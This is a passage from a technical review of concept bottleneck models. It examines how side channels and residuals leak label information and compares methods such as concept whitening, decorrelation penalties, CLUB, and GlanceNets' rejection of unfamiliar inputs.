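where DIV is a measure of the difference between the two distributions, such as total variation distance, and $\beta$ sets the price of relying on the channel. The model also learns $p(z)$ during this training. In a Hybrid CBM, for instance, $p(z)$ becomes a single learned vector that stands in for the channel's output on every image.

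The experiments covered five models with three random seeds. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with attributes such as "blond hair" and "beard". The labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the remaining attributes served as an incomplete concept set. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, which are enough to determine the sum.

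Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets, even on MNIST-Addition with label predictors that could have computed the sum from the concepts alone. Models tend to use an available side channel even when they don't need it, as probably happened in Sawada and Nakamura's CUB results. With the penalty, the Hybrid CBM and the concept embedding model reached high accuracy on MNIST-Addition while barely using the channel. The models with linear label predictors had either high accuracy with heavy use of the channel or low accuracy without it, because no linear formula gives the sum from the digits' identities. Concept Memory Reasoner should have avoided this tradeoff, but it did so only after Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from a decision tree.

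On CelebA, where the concepts are not enough to predict the labels accurately, the penalty's strength sets how much accuracy to give up. Debot and Marra compared versions of a Hybrid CBM that used a linear label predictor. The most accurate version reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. For the label "young", many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unnamed neurons. In the penalised model, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", and total weight shifted from the channel to the concepts. However, these weights may not show how much the model relies on the channel, because the concepts are 0s and 1s while the channel's neurons have no fixed scale. A small weight on a neuron with large values can still decide the label.

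The comparison of SIS with and without the penalty probably overstates the penalty's benefit somewhat. The penalised models learn a stand-in vector for the closed channel and are trained with it. For the unpenalised models, Debot and Marra used the channel's average output over the training set. If the channel outputs values near +1 for half the images and near −1 for the others, the average is 0, which the label predictor has never received. Part of the unpenalised models' low SIS may therefore come from the unfamiliar input. However, corrections to the concepts did raise accuracy more in the penalised models, and that result doesn't depend on the stand-in.

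Two methods that need less computation raised SIS less on CelebA. One sets the whole channel to zero for randomly chosen training batches. The other trains a separate predictor on the concepts alone and lets the channel add to its output, much like a post-hoc residual.

The penalty applies only to the channel, so it could push information back into the named concept scores. DIV does not penalize information hidden there, because the scores are available in both modes. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 and by preventing the label loss from adjusting the concept predictor through them. Without these precautions, training would favor leaking through the concepts again once the model lost its channel.

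In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed an alternative, regularising the channel or training it against an adversary so that it can't use the existing concepts. Debot and Marra argue that this separation doesn't limit the use of the channel, because information unrelated to the concepts can still pass through it. The separation can also do harm when the concepts suffice for the task. Concept Memory Reasoner then needs information about the concepts to pick a suitable rule, and a channel without that information would pick rules at random.

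## Decorrelation and independence losses

Koh and colleagues proposed keeping a side channel from using the named concepts, which can be done by penalizing statistical dependence between the channel and those concepts. Researchers have also tried to remove dependence among the named concepts, so that the score for "black wings" contains no information about the tail. Named scores that depend on one another more than the real traits do are leaking in the sense that ICL measures. If a side channel repeats the named concepts, the scores may be free of leakage, but the label predictor can predict from the channel instead, and correcting the scores then stops working.

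### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, address the named concepts. Their module replaces one normalisation layer of an image network. It first whitens the layer's features $z$, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

After this step every feature has a variance of 1 and no two features correlate. Rotating the features preserves both properties, and the module uses that freedom to line the concepts up with the axes. Given a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example images for each concept $j$, it looks for perpendicular unit vectors $q_j$ that maximise

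$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^\top\, \psi(z(x)),$$

so that images of airplanes get high values on the airplane axis. Training alternates between ordinary classification steps and, every 20 batches, an update of the rotation on the concept images. Axes without a concept go through the same whitening. They act as a side channel, since the network doesn't have to route its decision through the named axes.

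The module has little effect on accuracy. On Places365, with concepts taken from cropped objects in MS COCO, four networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy after one extra pass through the training data. ResNet-18 went from 54.5% to 53.9%, for example, and ResNet-50 from 54.7% to 54.9%. Chen and colleagues also measured the ratio of the cosine similarity between features of images showing different concepts to that between features of images showing the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts, without whitening, lowered it only to 0.85. A network can therefore classify concepts even when its features for them point in nearly the same direction.

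Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether whitening also prevents leakage. They used images of the digits 1 to 6, and the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4. The concepts were "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3", but they aligned only the first two with axes and left the module's other six axes unnamed. Most runs learned only one of the two concepts well. They chose a run that had an AUC above 0.9 for both and passed the purity checks of the original work, then trained a small convolutional network to predict each of the three concepts from the output of a single axis. It predicted every concept from every axis with over 95% accuracy.

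They offer two explanations. The first is that each axis of a convolutional network produces a map with an activation for each region of the image, while the AUC uses a single number that summarises the map. The second is that features can be uncorrelated without being independent. The experiment supports the first explanation much more directly. Whitening treats every position in every image as a separate sample, so it does not address patterns across positions. A map is in effect a small picture of the digit, so almost any filter's map is probably enough to recognise the digit.

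It is less clear that the label predictor in this model could use those patterns. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a network that pools and averages each map into one number before a final linear layer, and that number is close to the one used to compute the AUC. If a network had more layers after the module, they would receive the full maps.

The final layer provides further evidence. Its weight was 0.874 for the "is a 1" axis and 0.056 for the "is a 2" axis, although the two concepts matter equally for the task. The unnamed axes could probably also identify a 2, so the classifier had little need for the "is a 2" axis. Someone reading the weights would wrongly conclude that 2s hardly matter.

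Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between the axes. Unlike correlation, mutual information is zero only for independent quantities. But they warn that this isn't sufficient either, because independent axes can still mix concepts. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent of each other, yet each contains information about both $a$ and $b$.

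### The concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, apply a penalty to the last layer before the concept scores. Let $q_i$ be this layer's output for image $i$. For every concept, the loss compares all pairs of images in a batch. It adds up the cosine similarities of pairs with the same value of the concept to get $d_1$, and those of pairs with different values to get $d_2$:

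$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda\,|d_2|$$

Minimising this pulls together images that share a concept value and makes the outputs for other images perpendicular.

Despite its name, the formula compares images with each other, not concepts with each other. Two birds that agree on 100 of 112 traits contribute 100 times to $d_1$ and 12 times to $d_2$. In the majority-vote version of CUB, two photographs of the same species agree on every trait, so the loss only pulls them together and ends up grouping photographs largely by species. That should help concept accuracy, because the species determines the traits, but it does not push the concept scores to discard information about the species.

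With the orthogonal loss, concept accuracy on CUB rose from 93.2% to 96.4% for a joint CBM, from 94.8% to 97.0% for a concept embedding model and from 96.6% to 97.2% for an independent CBM. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou combine the loss with their own design, coop-CBM, which also predicts the label from the layer that feeds the concept scores. This extra prediction is meant to bring label information into that layer. On CUB, coop-CBM reached 83.6% label accuracy without the orthogonal loss and 84.1% with it, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary network.

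To check for leakage, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 at test time. Label accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.0% without the orthogonal loss and from 84.1% to 84.0% with it. On TIL, a set of cancer cell images, it fell from 53.4% to 52.8% and from 54.2% to 54.1%. These small drops suggest that the label predictor hardly relies on small differences between scores, such as 0.98 and 0.96. They don't show that the orthogonal loss is responsible, because the drops with and without it differ by only half a point, which is within the reported spread of the results. Rounding also keeps any information carried by the 0s and 1s, including the concept predictor's mistakes. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou acknowledge that they judged leakage by accuracy alone, and they leave open which concepts a model should make orthogonal.

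### Concepts that occur together

Chen and colleagues concede that full decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", which often appear together. They suggest whitening between broad topics and allowing correlation within each topic.

A small example shows what goes wrong without such an exception. Suppose half of the photographs in a dataset show sky, half show an airplane, and the two concepts agree in 90% of the photographs. Writing +1 for present and −1 for absent, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A network detects both perfectly, and a whitening step then decorrelates the two scores while changing them as little as possible. The new sky score is

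$$z_{\text{sky}} = 1.49\,c_{\text{sky}} - 0.75\,c_{\text{airplane}}.$$

After whitening, a photograph with sky and an airplane scores about 0.7 for sky, and one with sky and no airplane scores about 2.2. Someone who already knows that a photograph contains sky can therefore use its sky score to tell whether it also contains an airplane, which is concept leakage as defined here. The sky score had no leakage before whitening, so decorrelation has introduced leakage even though it was meant to remove it.

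Concept whitening has more freedom than this because the network learns its features and the whitening together. But two uncorrelated scores cannot both match concepts that correlate at 0.8. The correlations between the scores and their respective concepts can average at most 0.89.

Penalising mutual information has the same problem. If black wings and a black tail always occur together and half of the birds have them, the two traits together carry only 1 bit of information. Two accurate scores would each carry that bit, so they would be completely dependent. Making the scores independent limits them to at most 1 bit between them, so at least one has to be inaccurate. ICL would not reflect this error, because it is 0 for scores that are less related than they should be. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising mutual information only for concepts that we believe to be independent.

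### A residual that covariance misses

A side channel has no annotations to match, so forcing it to be independent of the concepts may seem harmless. The simplest approach is to reduce the covariance between the two to zero, but this removes only linear dependence.

Let a binary concept $C$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance. The residual $R$ is 0 when $C$ is 0, and +1 or −1 at random when $C$ is 1. On average $R$ is 0 whatever the value of $C$, so

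$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,R) = \mathbb{E}[CR] - \mathbb{E}[C]\,\mathbb{E}[R] = 0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 0.$$

Yet $R$ reveals $C$ completely. It is zero exactly when the concept is absent, so $I(C;R) = 1$ bit.

Whether this matters depends on the label predictor. Suppose the label is simply $C$ and a linear label predictor has to find it from the residual by computing $\sigma(wR + b)$. Because +1 and −1 are equally common, a weight of $w$ gives the same log loss as $-w$. The loss is convex, so its minimum lies at $w = 0$, and the trained predictor outputs 0.5 for every input. A predictor with a hidden layer of two ReLU units can compute

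$$\max(0,R) + \max(0,-R) = |R| = C$$

and gets every label right.

A linear label predictor no longer protects against leakage when there are more than two classes, because it picks the class with the highest total. With totals of $0$, $2R-1$ and $-2R-1$ for three classes, it picks the first when $R = 0$ and one of the other two when $R = \pm 1$. If the first species lacks black wings and the other two have them, the linear layer has used the residual's copy of "black wings" to tell the first species from the others.

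### Three ways to separate the residual from the concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues compared three methods that make a residual independent of the concepts. In all three, the label predictor trains on true concept values and the label loss adjusts only the residual, a scheme they call semi-independent training. The experiments therefore cover only the concept information that the residual repeats.

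**Iterative normalisation** concatenates the concept and residual values and whitens them together, using a fast approximation that runs for a chosen number of steps. Stopping after two steps, for example, leaves some correlation in place and keeps training stable. Because the method also decorrelates the concepts from one another, it again causes problems for concepts that naturally occur together, such as airplane and sky.

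**A cross-covariance penalty.** For a batch of $b$ images, with the concept values in a matrix $C$ and the residual values in a matrix $R$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decorr}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \big(\mathrm{Cov}_{CR}\big)_{ij}^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_{CR} = \frac{1}{b}\, C^\top R.$$

This loss leaves the concepts free to correlate with each other. As printed, though, the sum skips the entries where $i = j$. That is normal when a matrix compares a set of features with itself, since the diagonal then holds each feature's variance. Here the rows are concepts and the columns are residual units, so the diagonal pairs each concept with the residual unit of the same index. If the code follows the formula, each of those units can copy its concept without penalty, and a residual of 64 units could repeat 64 of CUB's 112 concepts. The printed formula also doesn't subtract the means, so the result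 is a covariance only if the concept or residual values already average zero.

**An upper bound on mutual information.** The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) uses a second network, $q(r \mid c)$, that learns to predict the residual from the concepts. The estimate compares how well it predicts an image's own residual with how well it predicts a residual drawn from any image:

$$\hat I(C;R) = \mathbb{E}_{p(c,r)}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\mathbb{E}_{p(r)}\big[\log q(r \mid c)\big]$$

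The model then trains its residual to make this difference small. If $q$ matches the true distribution $p(r \mid c)$, the estimate can't be lower than the mutual information. The exact formula subtracts the average of $\log p(r)$, while CLUB subtracts an average of $\log p(r \mid c)$. CLUB's average is no larger, because for any given $r$ the average of $\log p(r \mid c)$ over the concepts is at most $\log p(r)$.

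The guarantee no longer holds when $q$ is imperfect, as the zero-covariance example shows. Suppose $q$ is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the concept but whose variance is fixed. The mean of $R$ is 0 for both values of $C$, so $q$ is the same for both and the estimate is zero, although the true value is 1 bit (0.69 nats). If the variance can also depend on the concept, $q$ narrows around 0 when the concept is absent, because $R$ is concentrated there. With a minimum standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is then about 12.4 nats. This estimate is far too high, but minimizing it pushes the model to remove the copy.

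### Swapping in wrong concepts and wrong residuals

Zabounidis and colleagues argue that nobody knows how low a correlation or a mutual information estimate has to be before the residual is harmless. They instead test how the label predictor responds to three replacements:

- true concepts in place of the predicted ones, which is an ordinary intervention
- the concept predictions of another, randomly chosen image
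- a random residual

If the concept set is complete and the residual doesn't repeat the concepts, accuracy should fall to chance when the model receives another image's concepts and barely drop when it receives a random residual.

These tests used CUB, CIFAR-100 with its 20 superclasses as concepts, and OAI, a set of 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts and a four-level arthritis grade as the label. The residuals had up to 64 units. All results are label accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

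| Dataset | Model | No replacement | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| CUB | Residual, no separation | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| CUB | Cross-covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| CUB | Iterative normalisation | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| CUB | CLUB | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| OAI | No residual | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
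| OAI | Residual, no separation | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| OAI | Cross-covariance penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| OAI | Iterative normalisation | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
| OAI | CLUB | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, no separation | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative normalisation | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
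| CIFAR-100 | CLUB | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

On CUB, the unseparated model still identifies 75% of species correctly when it receives another bird's concepts, so it relies almost entirely on the residual. An ordinary intervention curve would not reveal this, because true concepts raise accuracy to 93%. Accuracy with true concepts also doesn't distinguish iterative normalisation from CLUB, since both reach 96%, but with another bird's concepts iterative normalisation keeps 60% accuracy and CLUB only 19%. Even with CLUB, a random residual lowers accuracy from 76% to 44%, so the label predictor still depends on the residual, although the concepts determine the species in this dataset.

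CLUB comes closest to full separation on OAI. A random residual lowers its accuracy by one point, and true concepts raise it to 94%, near the 96% of a model without a residual. Iterative normalisation appears equally well separated when it receives another patient's concepts, but it depends on the residual channel, since a random residual lowers its accuracy from 71% to 56%. Separation lowers CLUB's accuracy to 67% (first column), compared with 72% for the unseparated residual and 69% for the model without a residual.

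The concepts for CIFAR-100 are its 20 superclasses, an incomplete set that permits at most 20% accuracy without leakage. All four residual models reach 60%, so they all get class information from the residual. Without separation, the residual encodes the class itself, and neither the cross-covariance penalty nor iterative normalisation visibly changes that. With CLUB, the model needs both the concepts and the residual. Replacing the residual with a random one lowers the model's accuracy to 11%, exactly what the predicted superclasses achieve on their own. If the concepts are instead taken from another image, the superclass is right about one time in 20, so a perfectly separated model could score at most about 5%, and CLUB's 8% is only slightly higher.

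In this model, CLUB stopped the residual from repeating the superclass, but the residual still carries the information that distinguishes the five classes within each superclass.

The skipped diagonal may let the residual copy all 20 superclasses, which would explain why the cross-covariance penalty fails on CIFAR-100. Nonlinear dependence would also explain the failure, and the results don't distinguish the two explanations. The label predictor has one layer for CUB and CIFAR-100 and three for OAI, so on OAI it can also decode copies such as $|R|$.

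The methods differed more as the residual grew. On CUB and OAI, adding residual units steadily lowered accuracy with true concepts for the unseparated and cross-covariance models, but not for iterative normalisation or CLUB. On CIFAR-100, this accuracy peaked at about two units for the unseparated and cross-covariance models but kept rising for CLUB.

Zabounidis and colleagues also checked whether the two dependence measures predict accuracy with true concepts. On CIFAR-100 with 8 to 32 units, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while cross-correlation explained at most 13%. Results on CUB were mixed, and with four units cross-correlation explained 70% and estimated mutual information 8%. The mutual information estimate also comes from CLUB, and this favours the model trained to minimise it.

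### Noisy concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on CUB using each photograph's original annotations instead of the majority vote. A model without a residual reached 47% species accuracy with its predicted concepts but only 37% with the true ones. They treat these concepts as too noisy to be useful, but the higher accuracy with predicted concepts is itself a symptom of leakage, since the predictions are supposed to reproduce the annotations. The 37% is close to the best accuracy that Saralajew and colleagues later got from the same annotations (37.5%).

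With a residual, accuracy rose to between 73% and 77%, and the label predictor mostly ignored the concepts. The model without separation still scored 74% when given another bird's concepts. CLUB made the model rely more on its concepts, and its accuracy in the same test fell to 54%. Zabounidis and colleagues think that separation only does harm here because it forces the label predictor to use incorrect concepts.

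### What independence does to the residual

If the concept set is complete, independence would be enough to empty the side channel. The label $Y$ is then a function of the concepts, so the residual can't contain more information about the label than about the concepts:

$$I(R;Y) \le I(R;C) = 0$$

On CUB or OAI, a perfectly independent residual would therefore be useless for prediction, and the model would no longer contain the excess information. Debot and Marra objected that when the concept set is incomplete, independence does not limit what the residual adds once the concepts are known. On CIFAR-100, the residual may supply all of the missing 2.32 bits.

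Independence also limits what the residual can mean. Features such as fur are more common in some CIFAR-100 superclasses than in others, so a residual that recorded fur would carry information about the superclass. An independent residual must have the same distribution in every superclass. For example, one value might stand for "dolphin" among the aquatic mammals and "maple" among the trees.

The tumour example from Parisini and colleagues shows why this matters for interventions. Suppose the cancer has spread in 80% of patients with a high tumour grade and 20% of those with a low grade, and that grade is the only named concept. The residual can't simply record whether the cancer has spread, because that depends on the grade. But it can be a number between 0 and 1, equally likely to fall anywhere in that range for both grades:

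| Tumour grade | Residual if the cancer has spread | Residual if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Low | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 |

This residual is independent of the grade, but the two together determine exactly whether the cancer has spread. A residual of 0.5 means "spread" in a high-grade patient and "not spread" in a low-grade one. If the model misreads a low grade as high, it also gets the spread wrong, and correcting the grade fixes both. This helps accuracy, and a similar effect may help explain why true concepts raise CLUB's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60% to 83%. But a clinician who lowers the grade to see what the model would recommend also changes, without any sign, the model's reading of whether the cancer has spread.

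### Generative and language models

Models that generate images or text need a side channel even more than classifiers do, because no list of concepts can describe everything in a picture or a sentence. The concept bottleneck generative models of Ismail and colleagues pass information through a set of known concepts and an unnamed channel, and add an orthogonality loss to keep the two distinct. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adopts the same approach for models that fill in masked parts of a sequence. Its training objective is

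$$L_m + \alpha L_c + \beta L_o,$$

where the first term scores the filled-in parts and the second compares the predicted concepts with the known ones. The third minimises the cosine similarity between the embedding (a vector) of the known concepts and that of the unnamed channel. It builds on the same earlier orthogonality loss as Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's.

This condition is weaker than zero covariance. Suppose the known embedding is $(v, 0)$ and the unnamed one is $(0, v)$, where $v$ is a vector that encodes the concepts. The two are perpendicular for every input, so the loss is at its minimum, but the unnamed embedding holds an exact copy of the known one. A cross-covariance penalty would detect this copy because the two embeddings vary together across inputs. The cosine loss does guarantee that the two parts occupy different directions. That may help with steering, since changing the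 known embedding then doesn't directly change the unnamed one, but it doesn't restrict what information each contains.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial training to remove concept information from an unsupervised layer that sits beside the layer of named concepts in a text generator. This targets information more directly than a cosine loss does, but it can remove only information that the opposing network detects. In the zero-covariance example, a linear classifier trained on the residual would output 0.5 for every input, and the copy of $C$ would remain.

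Adversarial training of the channel also does not constrain the named scores, which can acquire information about the label in other ways. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues' companion model for classifying text has no unsupervised layer. They automatically score each training text on every concept, then set the score to 0 for concepts that ChatGPT had listed for a different class. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, to the level of an ordinary fine-tuned network. The concepts' training targets therefore depend on the class label, much as they do in VLG-CBM.

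The largest model of this kind is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). It has a concept module just before the layer that predicts tokens, with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. Training includes an independence loss, which has one term in the main run and two in the later one.

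Steerling-8B has unnamed information in two places. As *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lays out the computation, the model combines the embeddings of supervised and unsupervised concepts, removes this concept information from its internal representation to get a residual, and then adds the concept information back. With $k$, $u$ and $r$ for the known, unknown and residual parts and $W_y$ for the weights of token $y$, the token's score splits into three contributions:

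$$\ell_y = k^\top W_y + u^\top W_y + r^\top W_y$$

Madsen and colleagues describe the split as algebraically exact, but it would be exact for any choice of $k$ and $u$, because the residual is whatever remains. If a concept contributes a vector $e$ to the representation and the module removes only $0.6e$, the other $0.4e$ stays in the residual and affects the output without being attributed to the concept. Subtraction alone therefore doesn't make the residual independent of the concepts.

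Madsen and colleagues trained models across three orders of magnitude of computing power. They report that larger models separate the known and unknown parts more cleanly and route more of each prediction through concepts instead of the residual. This trend reflects their whole recipe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the independence loss.

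## GlanceNets: disentangled concepts and rejection of unfamiliar inputs

Forcing concept scores to be independent is a mistake when the real traits occur together, as airplanes and skies do. In *GlanceNets*, Emanuele Marconato, Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso instead aim for each score to follow one property of the scene that produced the image, whether or not that property correlates with others. Their model also makes no prediction when an input looks unlike its training data. The name is short for "aligned leak-proof conceptual networks".

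### Interpretability as alignment

GlanceNets assume that an image depends on a set of generative factors $G$, such as an object's shape, size and position. The factors may correlate because something else influences them all, but changing one does not change the others. For example, most photographs of airplanes show sky, but painting out the airplane leaves the sky in place.

People can understand some of these factors, and the concept scores $Z$ should match those. The scores are aligned with the factors if they meet two conditions:

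- **Disentanglement.** Each score depends on a single factor. As long as that factor stays the same, so does the score, whatever the other factors do.
- **Monotonicity.** As the factor increases, the score always rises or always falls.

A score that blends head tilt, hair colour and nose size fails the first condition. A score that depends only on temperature but puts the temperatures in scrambled order meets the first condition but not the second. Several scores may depend on the same factor, so a model with one score for temperature in Celsius and another for temperature in Fahrenheit could still be aligned.

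Alignment rules out leakage almost by definition. In the example of Havasi and colleagues, the fur score differs slightly between cats and dogs although both have fur, so it depends on something besides fur and isn't disentangled. Almudévar and colleagues similarly require that a score contain no information about the input beyond its own concept. It remains to be shown that training a GlanceNet produces aligned scores, and that the measure of alignment would detect it if the scores weren't aligned.

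To measure alignment, they fit a linear regression that predicts the true factors from the scores, a method known as linear DCI. Let $b_{ji}$ be the absolute weight of score $j$ in predicting factor $i$. Dividing each score's weights by their sum gives shares $\bar b_{ji}$, and

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \sum_j \rho_j H_j, \qquad H_j = -\sum_i \bar b_{ji}\log_n \bar b_{ji},$$

where $n$ is the number of factors and $\rho_j$ is score $j$'s share of all the weights. The result is 1 if every score helps to predict only one factor. With two factors, if each score puts 90% of its weight on its own factor and 10% on the other, alignment is 0.53.

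The regression predicts only the annotated factors, so the alignment measure can detect one annotated concept mixed into another, but not information from outside the annotated set. For example, if a "black wings" score also contains a trace of the species, and species is not an annotated factor, alignment can still be 1 because no regression weight reflects that trace.

### Leakage as a change in the data

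Marconato and colleagues explain leakage as a shift between training and test data. Some factors are fixed during training but vary at test time, so the model has had no chance to learn how to treat them. In the digit test they adapt from Mahinpei and colleagues, the training images contain only 4s and 5s, and the test images contain only the other digits.

They conclude from this that extra concept labels can't prevent leakage. They also argue that the better the scores match the varying factors, the more they reveal about the fixed ones, because the two groups are statistically dependent. That holds only for scores that match the concepts on the training images but not elsewhere. None of the test digits is a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts is always 0. Scores that also matched the concepts on the test digits would be constant and reveal nothing.

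Leakage also does not require statistical dependence between the factors. In the second GlanceNets experiment, described below, the fixed factor is the position of a shape in the image. Position is independent of the other factors because the dataset contains every combination of position, shape, size and rotation, yet leakage is far higher than in the digit test. The more likely cause is that a neural network's outputs for unfamiliar images depend on whatever features it happened to learn.

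This account also covers only part of what earlier researchers called leakage. The cats and dogs with identical fur and tails are all in the training data, so leakage between them occurs without any distribution shift.

### The model

A GlanceNet builds on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the image from them. The encoder gives each latent a mean and a spread instead of one fixed value. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty that keeps the latents close to a chosen distribution, the prior.

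The concept latents $z_J$ feed a linear label predictor, while the remaining, opaque latents are used only to reconstruct the image. Unlike the side channels in earlier designs, the opaque latents are not passed to the label predictor, so information can't leak into its predictions through them.

For an image $x$ with label $y$ and concept annotations $g$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z) + \lambda \log p(y \mid z_J)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) - \gamma\,\Omega(z, g).$$

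The first term rewards reconstruction and the second rewards predicting the label. The third penalizes straying from the prior, and $\Omega$ is the usual loss for predicting the annotated concepts. (The published formula adds $\Omega$ instead of subtracting it, which must be a mistake because it would reward wrong concepts.) Only a small part of the data needs concept annotations. Some are necessary because earlier theoretical work showed that a model can't learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data alone.

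The prior $p(z \mid y)$ is unusual in depending on the class. Each class has its own Gaussian, centred on a class prototype $\mu_y$, and the model learns these Gaussians jointly with its other parameters. The model needs them to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because they describe where familiar ones fall in the latent space.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Open-set recognition is the task of noticing that an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows. After training, a GlanceNet accepts an input only if it passes two checks:

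1. The input's latents must lie within a distance $\eta_y$ of at least one class prototype.
2. The decoder must reconstruct the input with an error below a threshold.

In the paper's illustration, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its encoding is far from both prototypes, and rejects an 8 because the decoder reconstructs it badly.

Each threshold is set to accept 95% of the training images, with a separate distance threshold for each class. The two checks can reject different images, so together they may reject up to 10% of the training images. The share could be higher for new images of the same kind, because the thresholds were fitted to the training images. The experiments do not include a rejection rate for familiar test images, so it is unknown how often a GlanceNet would reject them in practice.

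### Alignment compared with ordinary CBMs

The comparison of alignment used three datasets, dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA. dSprites contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of simple shapes, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. MPI3D shows objects held by a robotic arm, with varying colours, shapes, sizes, camera heights and positions. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the comparison used about 127,000 of them with ten attributes that an ordinary CBM can learn well, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses".

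The class labels were artificial. For dSprites, a random linear boundary in the space of continuous factors split the images into two classes of equal size. For the other two datasets, a clustering algorithm sorted the images into ten and four classes, respectively. Marconato and colleagues trained a GlanceNet and a joint CBM with the same encoder, varying the share of training images with concept annotations from 1% to 100%.

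GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and label accuracy was comparable in 14. The alignment margin reached 15 points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points with full annotation, smaller with 25% and 50% of the images annotated, and absent with 10%. With 1%, neither model aligned well.

On CelebA the two models predicted the ten attributes about equally accurately, so the extra alignment shows that a GlanceNet mixes the named concepts less, not that it predicts them better. But the experiment can't show whether a GlanceNet keeps other information about the label out of its scores. On dSprites and MPI3D the named concepts fully determine the label, so there is no other information about it to leak.

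Having too few latents may also have limited alignment. In the main experiments, the models had one latent per supervised concept and no opaque latents. The decoder had to rebuild a whole face from ten numbers, which pushes the encoder to store details such as pose or lighting in the "smiling" and "eyeglasses" scores. In an appendix, CelebA models with 10 or 30 opaque latents aligned better, and the one with 30 aligned best. That model also had an added penalty on dependence between latents, so the extra latents may not explain all of its gain.

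### The two leakage tests

In the digit test, the models learned their two concepts with no other task. The CBM had two latents, and the GlanceNet had two concepts and eight opaque latents. The classifier that then sorted the other digits into odd and even was a logistic regression on the two concept scores. Leakage is the distance of its accuracy from chance, stretched to run from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{leakage} = 2\,\big|\,\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|$$

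If the GlanceNet rejected an image, it received a random label.

The second test used dSprites. During training, the shape, size and rotation varied, but every sprite stayed near the centre of the image. In the second stage the sprites moved, and a logistic regression was trained to predict which of two regions a sprite was in from the five concept latents. The concepts describe only shape, size and rotation, so they should contain no information about position.

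Marconato and colleagues also tested a GlanceNet that accepts every input, to separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of the rejection step. The accuracies in brackets follow from the leakage formula.

| Model | Digits: leakage (accuracy) | dSprites: leakage (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | about 28% (64%) | 80% (90%) |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% (65%) | 98% (99%) |
| GlanceNet | about 2% (51%) | negligible (about 50%) |

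Without rejection, the GlanceNet leaked at least as much as the CBM in both tests, and considerably more on dSprites. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement "alone are not sufficient" and that the rejection step is critical. They explain in a later theoretical paper that disentangled representations tend to stop being disentangled on inputs far from the training data. For example, a score that responds only to shape for centred sprites may also respond to position for sprites at the edge.

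### How much of the drop comes from refusing

In the digit test, the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images. A random label is right half the time, so the rejected images contribute no leakage to the score, whatever their concept scores contain. If a model rejects a share $r$ of the images and leaks $L$ on the rest, the test reports

$$\text{measured leakage} = (1 - r)\,L.$$

Suppose the accepted images leak as much as they would without rejection, about 30%. Accuracy is then 65% on the accepted 15% of the images and 50% on the others:

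$$0.15 \times 0.65 + 0.85 \times 0.50 = 0.5225.$$

Refusal alone therefore lowers the leakage score from 30% to 4.5%, which is about nine tenths of the drop to 2%.

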